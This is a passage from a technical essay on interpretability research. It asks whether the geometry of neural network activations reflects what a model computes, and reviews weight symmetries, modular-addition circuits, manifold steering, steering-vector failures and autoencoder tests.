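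For example, suppose that a network scores four things on whether they are alive and whether they bark, and that its two hidden numbers are simply these two scores. Let $Q$ divide the first number by 4 and multiply the second by 4:

| | Hidden activation | After applying $Q$ |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (4, −1) | (1, −4) |
| Dog | (4, 1) | (1, 4) |
| Car | (−4, −1) | (−1, −4) |
| Barking toy | (−4, 1) | (−1, 4) |

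The cat starts 2 away from the dog and 8 away from the car, and ends up 8 away from the dog and 2 away from the car. The second layer compensates by multiplying the first number by 4 and dividing the second by 4, so all eight scores stay the same. Since $Q$ can change gradually, the solutions form a continuous family, and a network could move from one arrangement to the other without changing any output on the way.

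Braun and colleagues worked out the whole family, which includes more than these changes of coordinates. The first layer can also pass on parts of the input that the task doesn't need, as long as the second layer cancels them. This leaves so much freedom that the researchers could arrange the hidden activations for items in a hierarchy task in the shape of an elephant without changing the output.

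The premise that one geometry can support many functions is easier to show. If we swap the two rows of $W_2$ in the example, the network outputs the barking score where it used to output the score for being alive, but the hidden activations don't change.

This freedom can make common measurements misleading. When Braun and colleagues let the weights drift randomly within the family of solutions, a linear decoder fitted to the initial hidden activations soon became inaccurate, although the outputs never changed. Similarity scores between networks that computed the same function could also rise and fall unpredictably.

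They got a similar result with a non-linear network that recognises handwritten digits. After training it, they rearranged its hidden activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants, while requiring it to classify every training image as before. This is a weaker requirement than keeping the exact outputs, but even changes that preserved the outputs exactly, such as adding neurons that the next layer ignores, could hide the structure of the task.

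### What ties the geometry to the task

Small errors in the weights make some of these solutions better than others. An error in a second-layer weight does damage in proportion to the hidden activation that it multiplies, and an error in a first-layer weight does damage in proportion to the second-layer weights. With random errors of suitable size in both layers, the expected loss grows with

$$\|W_1X\|^2+\|W_2\|^2$$

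where $X$ contains all the inputs. This is the sum of the squares of all hidden activations and all second-layer weights. For the four things in the table, the sum is 70 before applying $Q$ and 84 afterwards. The smallest possible value is 20, and every network that reaches it puts the cat exactly twice as far from the car as from the dog. The only freedom left is to rotate or reflect the whole arrangement.

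Braun and colleagues proved this in general. If a two-layer linear network is as robust as possible to errors in its weights, the training data determine all distances and angles in its hidden layer. In the hierarchy task, items that are close in the hierarchy are then also close in the hidden layer. Making the weights as small as possible also determines the geometry, but it is usually a different geometry, in which the distances also reflect similarities among the inputs.

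Other desirable properties don't have this effect. Input noise does the same damage in every network that computes the same function, so it can't favour one geometry over another. Low error on new data is also compatible with the elephant.

### The same freedom in non-linear networks

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, extended the analysis to networks with one hidden layer of non-linear neurons. They catalogued many ways to change the weights without changing the function, and proved that all of these affect the hidden activations through three operations:

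- *Addition* puts in new neurons whose effects on the output are zero or cancel out.
- *Duplication* copies a neuron and divides its outgoing weights among the copies.
- *Scaling* multiplies a neuron's activation by a constant and divides its outgoing weights by the same constant.

The catalogue may not be complete, so the real freedom could be larger.

Their main example is a task called XOR. The inputs are the four pairs (±1, ±1), and the network has to tell pairs with different signs from pairs with the same sign. Two neurons are enough if each one replaces negative numbers with zero, a non-linearity called ReLU. Two of the solutions that training finds are

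$$f_{\text{difference}}=\frac{|x_2-x_1|-1}{\sqrt2},\qquad f_{\text{sum}}=\frac{1-|x_1+x_2|}{\sqrt2}$$

Both networks give 0.71 when the signs differ and −0.71 when they match. They are still different functions, because they give opposite answers at (0, 0), which isn't among the training inputs. Their geometries are also opposite. The difference network maps both same-sign pairs to a single point and puts the two different-sign pairs 2 apart, while the sum network does the reverse.

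We can now add the sum network's two neurons to the difference network, multiplying their incoming weights by 10 and setting their outgoing weights to zero. This doesn't change the output for any input. But the same-sign pairs are now 20 apart, while the different-sign pairs are still 2 apart, so the geometry resembles that of the sum network. This change illustrates both premises: the network's geometry changed but its function didn't, and two networks with different functions now have similar geometries.

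Theiss and colleagues proved that the range of similarity scores available to a ReLU network widens as it gets more neurons, up to a limit that doesn't depend on the function it computes. In many tests with high-dimensional inputs, the scores can come arbitrarily close to perfect agreement or perfect disagreement with any reference geometry. The proof guarantees this full range only with about 5,000 spare neurons for a test on 100 inputs, and about 500,000 for a test on 1,000. A narrower network may still have a great deal of freedom, but the proof does not show that every real network can take any shape.

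As in the linear case, small weights can make the geometry identifiable again. Among all the networks that compute the same function, those with the smallest sum of squared weights have no neurons that contribute nothing, because such neurons would increase the sum. Each remaining neuron also has a single best scaling. Each feature then counts in the geometry according to its contribution to the function. This result holds only under certain conditions. One is, roughly, that there is only one way to divide the work between neurons that respond on opposite sides of the same boundary. All the types of XOR solution that Theiss and colleagues found meet these conditions.

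But the rule selects a geometry for each function rather than for each task. The difference network and the sum network can both have minimal weights for the functions they compute, so knowing only that a network solves XOR isn't enough to predict which pairs it will merge.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

Modular addition is clock arithmetic, in which three hours after 10 is 1. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) argued that when small networks place the numbers on a circle for this task, they can use either of two algorithms.

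With twelve numbers, the number $k$ is at 30 × $k$ degrees. The *Clock* algorithm adds angles. To add 10 and 3, it adds 300 and 90 degrees to get 390 degrees, which is the same angle as 30 degrees, the position of 1. To add angles, the network has to multiply coordinates with one another, which the attention mechanism can do.

The *Pizza* algorithm uses the point midway between the two numbers. The sums 3 + 5, 2 + 6 and 9 + 11 all equal 8 on the clock face, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. It can do this using absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily.

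The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, but the answers are 8 and 10. The formulas for the score of a candidate answer $c$ show the same problem:

$$\text{Clock: }\cos\big(30^\circ(a+b-c)\big)$$

$$\text{Pizza: }\big|\cos\big(15^\circ(a-b)\big)\big|\cdot\cos\big(30^\circ(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor is 0.87 for 3 + 5. For 1 + 7 it is 0, so all twelve candidates get the same score. The algorithms would therefore make different errors, even though they start from the same circle.

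Zhong and colleagues trained networks on 59 numbers, with no pairs exactly opposite on a circle but many nearly opposite. The complete networks made no errors because they combined several circles that order the numbers differently, and pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not on another. A plot of the embeddings would have shown circles both in a network with constant attention and in one with ordinary attention, but the two behaved differently when the researchers removed all but one circle. The constant-attention network's overall accuracy fell to 32.8%, and its accuracy for certain differences between the two numbers fell to zero. The ordinary network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference between the numbers. The Pizza formula also explained 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

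McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) doubt that these are two different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they argue that both approximate the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 is 10. On their account, each circle narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and a few circles together single out one. They accept that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can carry out this procedure, so the disagreement is partly about how much detail counts as part of an algorithm.

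Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues published and examined the signals that enter its neurons after the attention step. For the circle they plotted, the signals formed a filled disc of midpoints, just as in the Pizza network. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave nearly the same picture for both kinds of attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

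This is good evidence that the two kinds of network have similar geometry at that stage. But inferring a shared algorithm from a shared shape is risky for the reasons already given, and the networks that Zhong and colleagues measured differed in a way that still needs an explanation. On a scale from 0 (the correct answer's score depends only on the difference between the two numbers) to 1 (the difference is irrelevant), they scored 0.17 and 0.85. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) mentions the unified account but still describes the Clock and the Pizza as two solutions. Whoever is right, the circle of embeddings is compatible with both algorithms.

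### Features of the activations

A shape can be irrelevant to the computation even in a network nobody has tampered with. In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Chughtai and Bushnaq distinguish features of the *activations*, which help describe how the activations are distributed, from features of the *model*, which the model uses in its computations. They warn that methods such as PCA and sparse autoencoders, which examine one layer's activations in isolation, are likely to find features of the activations.

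In a simple version of one of their examples, a network receives pairs of numbers $(x, y)$ that all lie on a circle, and outputs $x + y$. Its activations may form a perfect circle because the data does, but the network doesn't use the circle. Its output depends on only one direction in the plane, and it would add the numbers in the same way if they didn't lie on a circle.

A network's calculations can also create structure that it doesn't use. In another example, ten neurons approximate $x^2$. The next layer reads a single direction in their ten-dimensional space, and the nine directions perpendicular to it have no effect on the output. The activations still trace a curve through the space as $x$ varies, and PCA won't necessarily find the one direction that matters. In a large layer that computes thousands of such functions at once, even unused directions could look meaningful, because the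 inputs that activate them most would tend to involve the same subtask.

Even when the model does use a curve, an autoencoder may divide it differently than the later layers do. The autoencoder might learn 500 directions for small segments of the curve, while the later layers rely on 100 directions that divide it more coarsely in most places and more finely in a few important ones. The activations alone don't show which segments are important.

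Chughtai and Bushnaq suggest using more information about the model, such as by analysing several layers together or breaking down the weights directly. One commenter objects that weights alone aren't enough either, because you can't judge whether a classifier that separates A from B is safe without knowing what A and B are, and finding that out requires looking at how the network responds to real inputs. This seems right, so activations are still necessary evidence, though they aren't enough to support a claim about what the model uses.

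### What training selects

The strongest reason to trust geometry anyway is that training doesn't lead to just any solution. Braun and colleagues needed a special optimisation to produce their elephants, and nobody trains language models that way. Before they altered it, their digit network, trained in the usual way from small random weights, had a geometry that reflected the classes of digits. They point out that this fits a common view that gradient descent tends towards solutions with small weights or similar properties. Weight decay also pushes towards small weights. But the theorems are about networks that have a single hidden layer and reach the exact minimum, so they don't show how closely a language model's geometry must follow its computation.

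The XOR experiment suggests that training greatly narrows the possible geometries but still leaves more than one. Theiss and colleagues trained 1,000 networks from random weights, and 296 of them solved the task almost perfectly. Ignoring differences in scaling and neuron order, these 296 fell into only six clusters, so training had excluded nearly all of the possible geometries. But 140 of the networks relied on the difference between the two inputs and 156 on their sum, so which pairs a network merged was close to a 50/50 chance.

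Theiss and colleagues argue that language models needn't be less varied just because predicting all kinds of text is very hard. Harder tasks have fewer solutions for a model of a given size, but developers also make models larger as the tasks get harder, which can keep the number of possible solutions from shrinking.

Even a shape that training produces reliably may come from the data rather than from the computation of interest. For example, the circle of months in the word vectors that Karkada and colleagues studied comes from the data. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* extends their theory to other symmetries in text and derives the circle of fifths, a standard arrangement in music theory, in vectors for musical chords. If a shape can be predicted from word counts alone, finding it in a language model is weak evidence about what the later layers do with it.

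For example, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports the usual circle of months at the month's own token in Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. However, the paper's interventions indicate that the model answers "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February. At the layer and token where the model adds the numbers, the researchers found no reliable circle of months. They did find circles that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 steps, which suit ordinary decimal addition. The geometry at that point did reflect the computation, but it wasn't the circle one would expect from a question about months.

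## Testing by intervention whether the model uses the shape

An intervention changes an activation while the prompt stays the same, so any change in the answer must come through that activation. This lets researchers test a claim about shape by predicting how the model will behave. Suppose a model answers "Wednesday" when asked what day comes two days after Monday, and its activations for the seven possible answers lie on a loop in calendar order. If the later layers use the loop, moving the activation forward a seventh of the way around it should change the answer to "Thursday".

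To make this a test, the researcher has to specify the change beforehand, for example a rotation in the loop's plane at layer 20, applied only at the last token. The prediction also needs a number, such as that the next day becomes the most probable answer in at least 80% of 49 prompts. Finally, the researcher should set a limit on side effects. If the total probability of all words other than weekdays rises by 30 percentage points, the edit has probably damaged the model, even if "Thursday" is the most probable answer.

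Ruling out other ways the edit could change the answer is harder. The edit may raise the score of the word "Thursday" without involving any calendar. Asking for the answer in French would help, because a vector tied to the English word wouldn't produce "jeudi". *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) warns of a similar problem with benchmarks, where steering can raise the benchmark score by exploiting the question template or favouring one answer label. If "A" usually marks the true statement in a quiz, a vector that only favours "A" will look like a truth vector until someone swaps the labels.

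Different interventions on the same object can also support each other. *Emergent Structured Representations Support In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* isolates a subspace of the residual stream that several contexts share. Removing it made the model much worse at the task, though removals often do damage for unrelated reasons. But restoring it also recovered the model's performance on corrupted inputs, which is hard to explain unless the subspace carries something that the later layers use.

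### Curved and straight paths

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B simple questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. They recorded the layer 28 residual stream at the last token and reduced it to 64 dimensions with PCA. They then averaged the activations of all prompts with the same correct answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages.

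They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For weekdays, an output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other words combined. Before fitting the curve, they took the square root of each probability so that the ordinary distance between two outputs would be a standard measure of how much the distributions differ.

In the first comparison, the researchers did not intervene on the model. They correlated the distance between each pair of points along the activation curve with the distance between the corresponding points along the output curve. They then did the same using straight-line distances between activations.

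Wurgaft and colleagues then steered the model from one day to another. To get from Tuesday to Friday, for example, they replaced the activation with each of 50 points between the average activations for the two days, either along the curve or along a straight line, and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. Along the curve, probability moved from each day to the next, but along the straight line it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more probable than any day. They measured this by adding up how far the outputs strayed from the output curve along each path.

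Finally, they reversed the test by choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it. The search started from a straight line. An $R^2$ of 1 would mean the path they found lies exactly on the steering path along the activation curve.

| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of distances, curve with curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
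| Correlation of distances, straight line with curve | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Straying of outputs, curved steering | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Straying of outputs, straight steering | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
| $R^2$ of the path found from outputs | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| $R^2$ of a straight line | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Steering along the curve does better in every comparison, and straight steering strays 2.8 times as far on average. Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the two curves are two views of the same conceptual geometry, and that steering means finding the right geometry rather than the right direction.

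### What layer 28 would show anyway

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so by layer 28 it has nearly finished computing its answer. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, studied the same model on 144 questions about months. Editing the activation of the month named in the question changed the answer mainly in the first two thirds of the layers. In the last third, editing the last token's activation towards the average activation for a different answer worked instead. On ordinary text from Wikipedia, the angles between activations began to track differences between the model's predictions only in those late layers. We should therefore expect distances at layer 28 to resemble distances between outputs, whether or not the model used a curve to compute its answer.

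The ages show how much of the agreement comes from the method. Wurgaft and colleagues supplied the order of the ages when they fitted the curve. Suppose that neither the activations nor the outputs contained any order, so that all 91 ages were equally far from one another in each space. A curve drawn through the ages from 10 to 100 would have steps of nearly equal length in both spaces. The distance along either curve would reflect the number of years between two ages, so the correlation between the two sets of distances would be almost exactly 1. The straight-line distances would all be the same, so they would have no correlation with the distances along the curve. This is close to the reported pattern of 0.999 and 0.36. Even if the steps had random lengths, anywhere from zero to twice the average and unrelated between the two spaces, the correlation between distances along the two curves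 would be about 0.98.

The steering results have the same weakness. In this unordered case, steering along a straight path from 36 to 91 would change the model's answer from one to the other without producing any of the ages between them. The curved path would produce the intermediate ages in order, because the researchers drew it through the averages for those ages. The outputs would also stay close to the output curve, which passes through the same ages in the same order.

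The weekday and month results are more informative because the order came from the activations, as the angle in their two leading components, and didn't have to match the calendar. The straight-line correlation of 0.89 for weekdays also suggests that the activations put neighbouring days closer together. The search from outputs back to activations is better evidence too, at least for weekdays. It could use 32 dimensions, and eight probabilities that add up to 1 can fix at most seven of them, so the path could have ended up far from the activation curve.

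The two steering methods also differ in a way unrelated to curvature. Curved steering replaced only the 64 PCA components and kept the rest of each prompt's activation, whereas straight steering replaced the entire activation. A straight path within the same 64 dimensions would be a fairer comparison.

A better test of the curve would be to fit it to the even ages only and then steer the model to the point halfway between 50 and 52. If the model uses a continuous curve, it should answer 51. If it treats the ages as unordered, its answers should be a mixture of 50 and 52. Because 51 was left out of the fit, the curve could not pass this test just by going through the points it was fitted to.

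Wurgaft and colleagues repeated their analysis on the small model of a car in a valley that Goodfire also uses as an example. Distances along the two curves correlated at 0.99, but the researchers had calculated the "outputs" from the distances between activations, so a high correlation was almost inevitable. The smooth and garbled images of the car are better evidence.

The language experiments establish that the last token's activation at layer 28 determines the answer, but not that the model works out "four days after Monday" by moving around a loop. Wurgaft and colleagues leave such intermediate steps to future work. Interventions by Feucht and colleagues on the same model suggest that it uses ordinary addition instead.

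### Moving a belief without widening it

Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had earlier steered along curves in *The Shape of Beliefs*. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn at random from a bell curve. The model's probabilities for the next number can be read as a belief about the bell curve's mean and spread. When only the true mean varied, the activations at layer 15 traced a curve, and when only the spread varied, they traced another curve. Steering along the first curve changed the mean of the model's predictions and kept their spread nearly constant over a range of values. Steering in a straight line had the side effect of widening the spread.

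Layer 15 is close to the end of this 16-layer model, so the earlier objection applies here too. But the widening isn't what the simplest account of the last steps would predict. If those steps turned activations into scores linearly, an activation halfway between two others would get scores halfway between theirs. The scores for a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ are $-(x-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant, and averaging two of them gives

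$$-\frac{(x-\mu_1)^2+(x-\mu_2)^2}{4\sigma^2}=-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(x-\frac{\mu_1+\mu_2}{2}\right)^2+\text{constant}$$

This is a bell curve halfway between the two, with the same spread. The widening must therefore come from non-linear processing or from outputs that deviate from exact bell curves, perhaps in the tails.

An independent reproduction recovered both curves and both steering results. It also confirmed that adding a curve for the mean to a curve for the spread predicts the activations well near the point where the curves meet, but badly for combinations of mean and spread farther from it.

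The effect of steering was reproduced, but one set of figures was not. Sarfati and colleagues had reported that probes for intermediate means could be interpolated accurately from their neighbours, but the match was much lower in the reproduction, even with the original code. An apparent change in the probes' dimension at the last layer also disappeared when a different optimiser trained them, so that change was partly a product of how the probes were fitted.

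### Order and identity in separate parts

Steering along straight lines often works, even for numbers, which models tend to represent on curves. Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026) propose in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* that this is because a model can use different parts of one curve for different operations.

They trained a very small attention model to read a sequence of numbers between 1 and 1,000 and give the largest so far at every step. It has two jobs: attention must pick out the largest number, and the output step must identify which number it is. Attention scores are dot products between the numbers' vectors. When the current number is 3 and an earlier one was 5, the model needs

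$$E_3\cdot E_5 > E_3\cdot E_3$$

so the vector for 5 must be longer than the vector for 3. The most economical way to achieve this for all numbers is to put them on a single ray from the origin, with larger numbers further out. But the output step also uses dot products, with no added constants, so it would name the same number for every point on the ray. The vectors need a second component to distinguish the numbers.

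The trained model got more than 99.9% of its answers right, and its number vectors formed a curve. Hindupur and colleagues took the direction of greatest variance as the order component and everything perpendicular to it as the identity component. They then swapped these components between numbers.

Suppose that the sequence is 5, 3, 8, and that we give the 5 the order component of a 9. Attention should now treat it as larger than 8, so the model should still answer "5" after the 8 arrives. If we instead give the 5 the identity component of a 9, the model should answer "9" at first and then "8". Hindupur and colleagues measured how often such changes occurred:

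| Part taken from the larger number | Changed which number attention picked | Changed which number the model named |
|---|---|---|
| Order component | 40% | under 1% |
| Identity component | under 3% | 92% |
| Whole vector | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The two parts clearly have different functions, although the order component is often not enough to change which number attention selects, especially when the numbers are close together. Comparison swaps along other directions had no effect, but they also made smaller changes. The experiment does not establish that large models separate these functions in the same way.

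The model uses the curve, but no single operation uses all of it. Only moving whole vectors along the curve would have shown a strong effect, but not that different operations use different parts of it. A probe would also have been misleading, because one trained to read off the numbers' values reached an $R^2$ of 0.981 but pointed about 78 degrees away from the order direction.

### The clearest layer and the layer that matters

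Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, looked for the layers that contain a particular shape, a gap between one-digit and two-digit numbers, and for the layers that use it. In six language models, the distance between the activations of two numbers depended roughly on their ratio, plus an extra distance if only one of them was below 10. Cacioli had registered the main hypotheses before collecting data, including a control prediction that no gap would appear at 15. The gap at 10 appeared in all the middle layers examined, and the control prediction held.

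In one of the models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Cacioli then pushed activations along the direction separating the two groups while the model judged which of two numbers was larger. The model answered almost every question correctly, so Cacioli measured its confidence, the gap between the scores of the two answers. These are the changes at the largest push:

| Layer | Change in confidence | Change from random pushes of the same size | Ratio |
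|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.621 | 0.009 | 70 |
| 8 | 0.242 | 0.006 | 44 |
| 16 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 11 |
| 23 | 0.058 | 0.002 | 34 |
| 27 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 12 |

The gap between the groups is clearest in the middle and later layers, where intervening has little effect. Cacioli concludes that the layer with the most interpretable geometry isn't the one responsible for the model's behavior. That would make the formation claim true and the use claim false at the same layer.

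But the pushes weren't equally strong. Cacioli scaled each push by the size of the layer's probe weights, which shrink when activations grow, as residual-stream activations usually do with depth. If a later layer held the same arrangement at three times the size, its probe weights would be a third as large, and the push would be a ninth as large relative to the activations. Random pushes also had less effect in later layers, which fits this explanation. Pushing along the direction at layer 23 still had 34 times the effect of a random push, so the paper goes too far in calling the later layers "causally inert".

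The findings of Haim and McNamee suggest another explanation. If the model has already passed the information to the last token by layer 16, a direction learned from the numbers themselves may no longer be the right one to edit. The choice of which tokens to edit would then matter as much as the choice of layer.

Even the largest effect was modest compared with the model's usual confidence of around 8. At layer 8, the push lowered confidence instead of raising it. If Cacioli had predicted the direction of the effect in advance, the prediction would have been wrong at one of the two layers.

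### When steering vectors fail

If geometry determines what steering does, we should also be able to predict from the activations where steering will fail. Joschka Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested this on Llama 2 7B with 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each steering vector was the average difference between the activations for answers that show a behaviour and answers that don't. Steering had the intended effect on average across all sets, but it pushed about a third of individual answers the wrong way. This share ranged from 3% to 50% between sets.

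Behaviours tended to be harder to steer when the individual differences agreed less in direction with their average, and when the two kinds of activation separated less clearly along the steering vector. Both measurements are easy to compute before steering, so they could be used to identify behaviours that are likely to be hard to steer. But the evidence is correlational, and a badly written set of questions could cause both scattered differences and poor steering.

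Braun also trained classifiers to separate the activations, and they did so without overlap even for behaviours that were hard to steer. But Braun scored the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations used to train them, each with 4,096 coordinates, so they could have separated randomly labelled groups just as well. The result therefore doesn't show that the model represents these behaviours clearly but doesn't use the representation.

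When Braun varied how the training prompts were written, the resulting vectors for the same behaviour worked about equally well on average, even though the cosines between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Some of the difference comes from recording activations at different tokens. But vectors with a cosine of 0.07 are nearly perpendicular, so they can't both be the single direction for that behaviour.

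How well steering works may depend partly on the model's output step. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) compared 24 families of concepts and found that steering worked best for concepts whose directions lined up with that step. Some other concepts were present in the activations, but steering had no effect on them. A successful intervention may therefore be better evidence of how directly a vector reaches the output than of how the model represents the concept.

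*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) proposes instead that the relevant geometry differs from one input to the next, so two vectors at the same angle to a concept can have different effects. This could be true, but a theory with a separate geometry for every input can explain any failure afterwards. To be testable, it has to predict from the activations, before steering, which inputs will be hard to steer.

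An intervention may also fail because of the method used. According to *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026), hundreds of concepts that seemed impossible to steer could be steered after small changes in the tokens and layers used to extract their vectors. This makes it hard to show that a model has no usable direction for a concept. But researchers who keep changing the method until steering works need to test the final version on new prompts and try the same number of versions on random concepts.

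### 950 concepts and an autoencoder

In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla set out to make the linear representation hypothesis falsifiable. If a steering vector encodes a concept, breaking the vector down with a sparse autoencoder should reveal the autoencoder's feature for that concept. Shukla tested this for 950 concepts, using four ways of making steering vectors at five layers of the small model Gemma-2-2B-IT. The matching feature was among the top 20 features in at most 0.4% of cases, and no combination of method and layer did significantly better than chance. The vectors that changed the model's behaviour most were nearly perpendicular to the features for their concepts.

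Only about four of the 950 concepts (0.4%) had a match. This failure is less decisive than it looks, because the prediction also depends on the autoencoder having a single feature for the concept, on that feature having the right label, and on the autoencoder being able to break down a steering vector at all.

There is good reason to doubt the last of these. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) cites work by Mayne and colleagues, who found that steering vectors fall outside the data on which autoencoders train and contain negative amounts of some features. A steering vector from sad to happy might be the "happy" direction minus the "sad" direction, and autoencoders of this kind can't represent the subtraction because they can only add features.

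A steering vector can also work without resembling the feature. Suppose the feature's direction is (1, 0) and the second coordinate has no effect on the later layers. The steering vector (1, 10) then changes the feature exactly as much as (1, 0) does, but its cosine with the feature is only about 0.1. Training the vector by gradient descent doesn't shrink the second coordinate unless something penalises it.

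A positive control would help to determine whether the hypothesis or the autoencoder is at fault. A researcher could take ordinary activations, add a known feature's direction to half of them, and compute a steering vector from the difference. If the autoencoder fails to recover this planted feature, the 950 failures are no evidence against the hypothesis. If it recovers planted features but fails on real concepts, the case against the hypothesis becomes much stronger, though mislabelled or split features could still explain the failures. Without this control, the result is evidence that the concept is not linear, the autoencoder is not faithful, or both. The result does count fully against the common inference that a vector must encode a concept because it produces the corresponding behaviour.

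### Training the shape into the model

All these interventions edit activations in an already trained model. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, instead trained models to have a particular geometry and examined the effect on their behaviour.

In the task, a model receives one of four nonsense words, such as "baf", answers "left" or "right", and is told how much money the answer earned. Occasionally, all the correct answers switch sides without warning. A model that has learned each word separately must make a mistake on every word before it recovers, while one that has inferred the two hidden contexts can recover after one mistake by reversing its answers for all four words.

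Zeng and Wang found that the models' geometry was more regular in the sessions where they made this inference. Changing the context tended to move the activations for different words in the same direction. For example, the change might move "baf" from (0, 0) to (0, 1) and "teq" from (1, 0) to (1, 1). Both activations move by (0, 1), so a later layer that can read the context from "baf" can also read it from "teq".

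They then trained models with a penalty on differences between such moves, without training them to predict the task's text. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 43.2%. Ordinary training on examples of the task raised it to 76.1% and made the moves more parallel. The penalty's effect depended on which layers they applied it to. In the lower layers, it raised accuracy on the first word that could reveal an inference by about 5 percentage points, which was not significant. The increase was 17 points in the middle layers and 21 in the higher ones.

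This is better evidence that the models use the shape than a correlation would be, because the researchers changed the geometry and the models' behaviour changed too. But the researchers needed to know which context each trial belonged to in order to calculate the penalty. The training therefore gave the models information about the hidden structure as well as a shape, and that information alone may have helped. The same information did little in the lower layers, which is some evidence against this explanation, but those layers may not yet have gathered enough from the earlier trials to use it.

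To separate the two explanations, a researcher could use the same context labels to reward a different shape, such as two well-separated clusters with no parallel moves. If inference improved just as much, the labels would explain the gain. A second control could keep the penalty for parallel moves but shuffle the contexts. If the hypothesis is right, neither control will improve inference as much as the original penalty.

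Parallel moves also don't seem to be enough. On a scale where 1 means perfectly parallel, the penalty raised the score in the higher layers to about 0.87. The models trained on the task averaged 0.64 over all layers, yet made the inference far more often. The two averages cover different layers, so the comparison is rough.

### Unnatural activations and unrestricted maps

Editing an activation can create one that no text would produce. The point halfway between the average activations for Monday and Thursday may be one. Nonsense output from that point may show only that the later layers never learned to handle it, not that they ignore the straight direction in normal use. An edit can also succeed through a mechanism that ordinary text never activates.

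Researchers can reduce this risk by copying activations from real prompts instead of constructing new ones. They should also report how far each edited activation lies from its nearest natural neighbours, compared with the usual distance between natural activations. Unnatural edits can still be useful. A vector with the order of 9 and the identity of 5 never occurs in the model that Hindupur and colleagues trained, and this mismatch let them tell the two parts apart.

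The second limit concerns the map from activations to the supposed variables. Sutter and colleagues (2025) showed that if this map can be any non-linear function, researchers can align almost any algorithm with any network. For example, a network might have memorised the answers to all 49 weekday questions, with a different activation for each. A flexible enough map can label every activation with the angle that a clock-face algorithm would have computed for that question. To "change the angle", researchers use the map to find an activation from a question whose answer matches the one the algorithm would give with the new angle, and put that activation into the network. The network then gives that answer, so every intervention succeeds even though the network never computes an angle.

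Restricting the map to linear functions avoids the problem but rules out curves by assumption. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest fitting the map to naturally occurring activations, so that its coordinates are positions on a curve the data already follow. This excludes many artificial solutions, but a curve drawn through labelled points in a known order can still act partly as a lookup table. Testing it on values left out of the fit would be a stronger safeguard, because a lookup table built from even ages, for example, has no entry for 51.

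## Judging a failed prediction: hypotheses that were narrowed or dropped

A researcher can make a test pass by using an over-flexible map, but also by rewording the hypothesis after each failure until it fits the data. Some rewording is how science normally improves, so we need a way to tell useful revisions from evasive ones.

### Progress and rescue

Around 1970, the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a rule for judging revisions to a hypothesis after a failed prediction. A revision is progress if it predicts something new that researchers then find, and a rescue if it only accounts for the failure. The proposals of Neptune and Vulcan each predicted a new planet, but astronomers found only Neptune, so only that proposal was progress.

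Philosophers disagree about what counts as a new fact. Interpretability researchers have often saved all the activations before they think of a hypothesis, so few facts are new in the sense that nobody could have known them. Elie Zahar, who worked with Lakatos, suggested that a fact counts as new if the researcher didn't use it to build the revision. This standard suits interpretability better. The rule also depends on hindsight, because a rescue can still lead to a successful prediction years later.

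By this rule, Park and colleagues made progress when their theory of hierarchical concepts correctly predicted the scores of held-out words. Researchers still dispute the narrowing of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis from a claim about distances to one about neighbours. Three other hypotheses have histories long enough to judge in more detail.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. For *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random games. The training data listed only the squares played, without the board or the rules, yet the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

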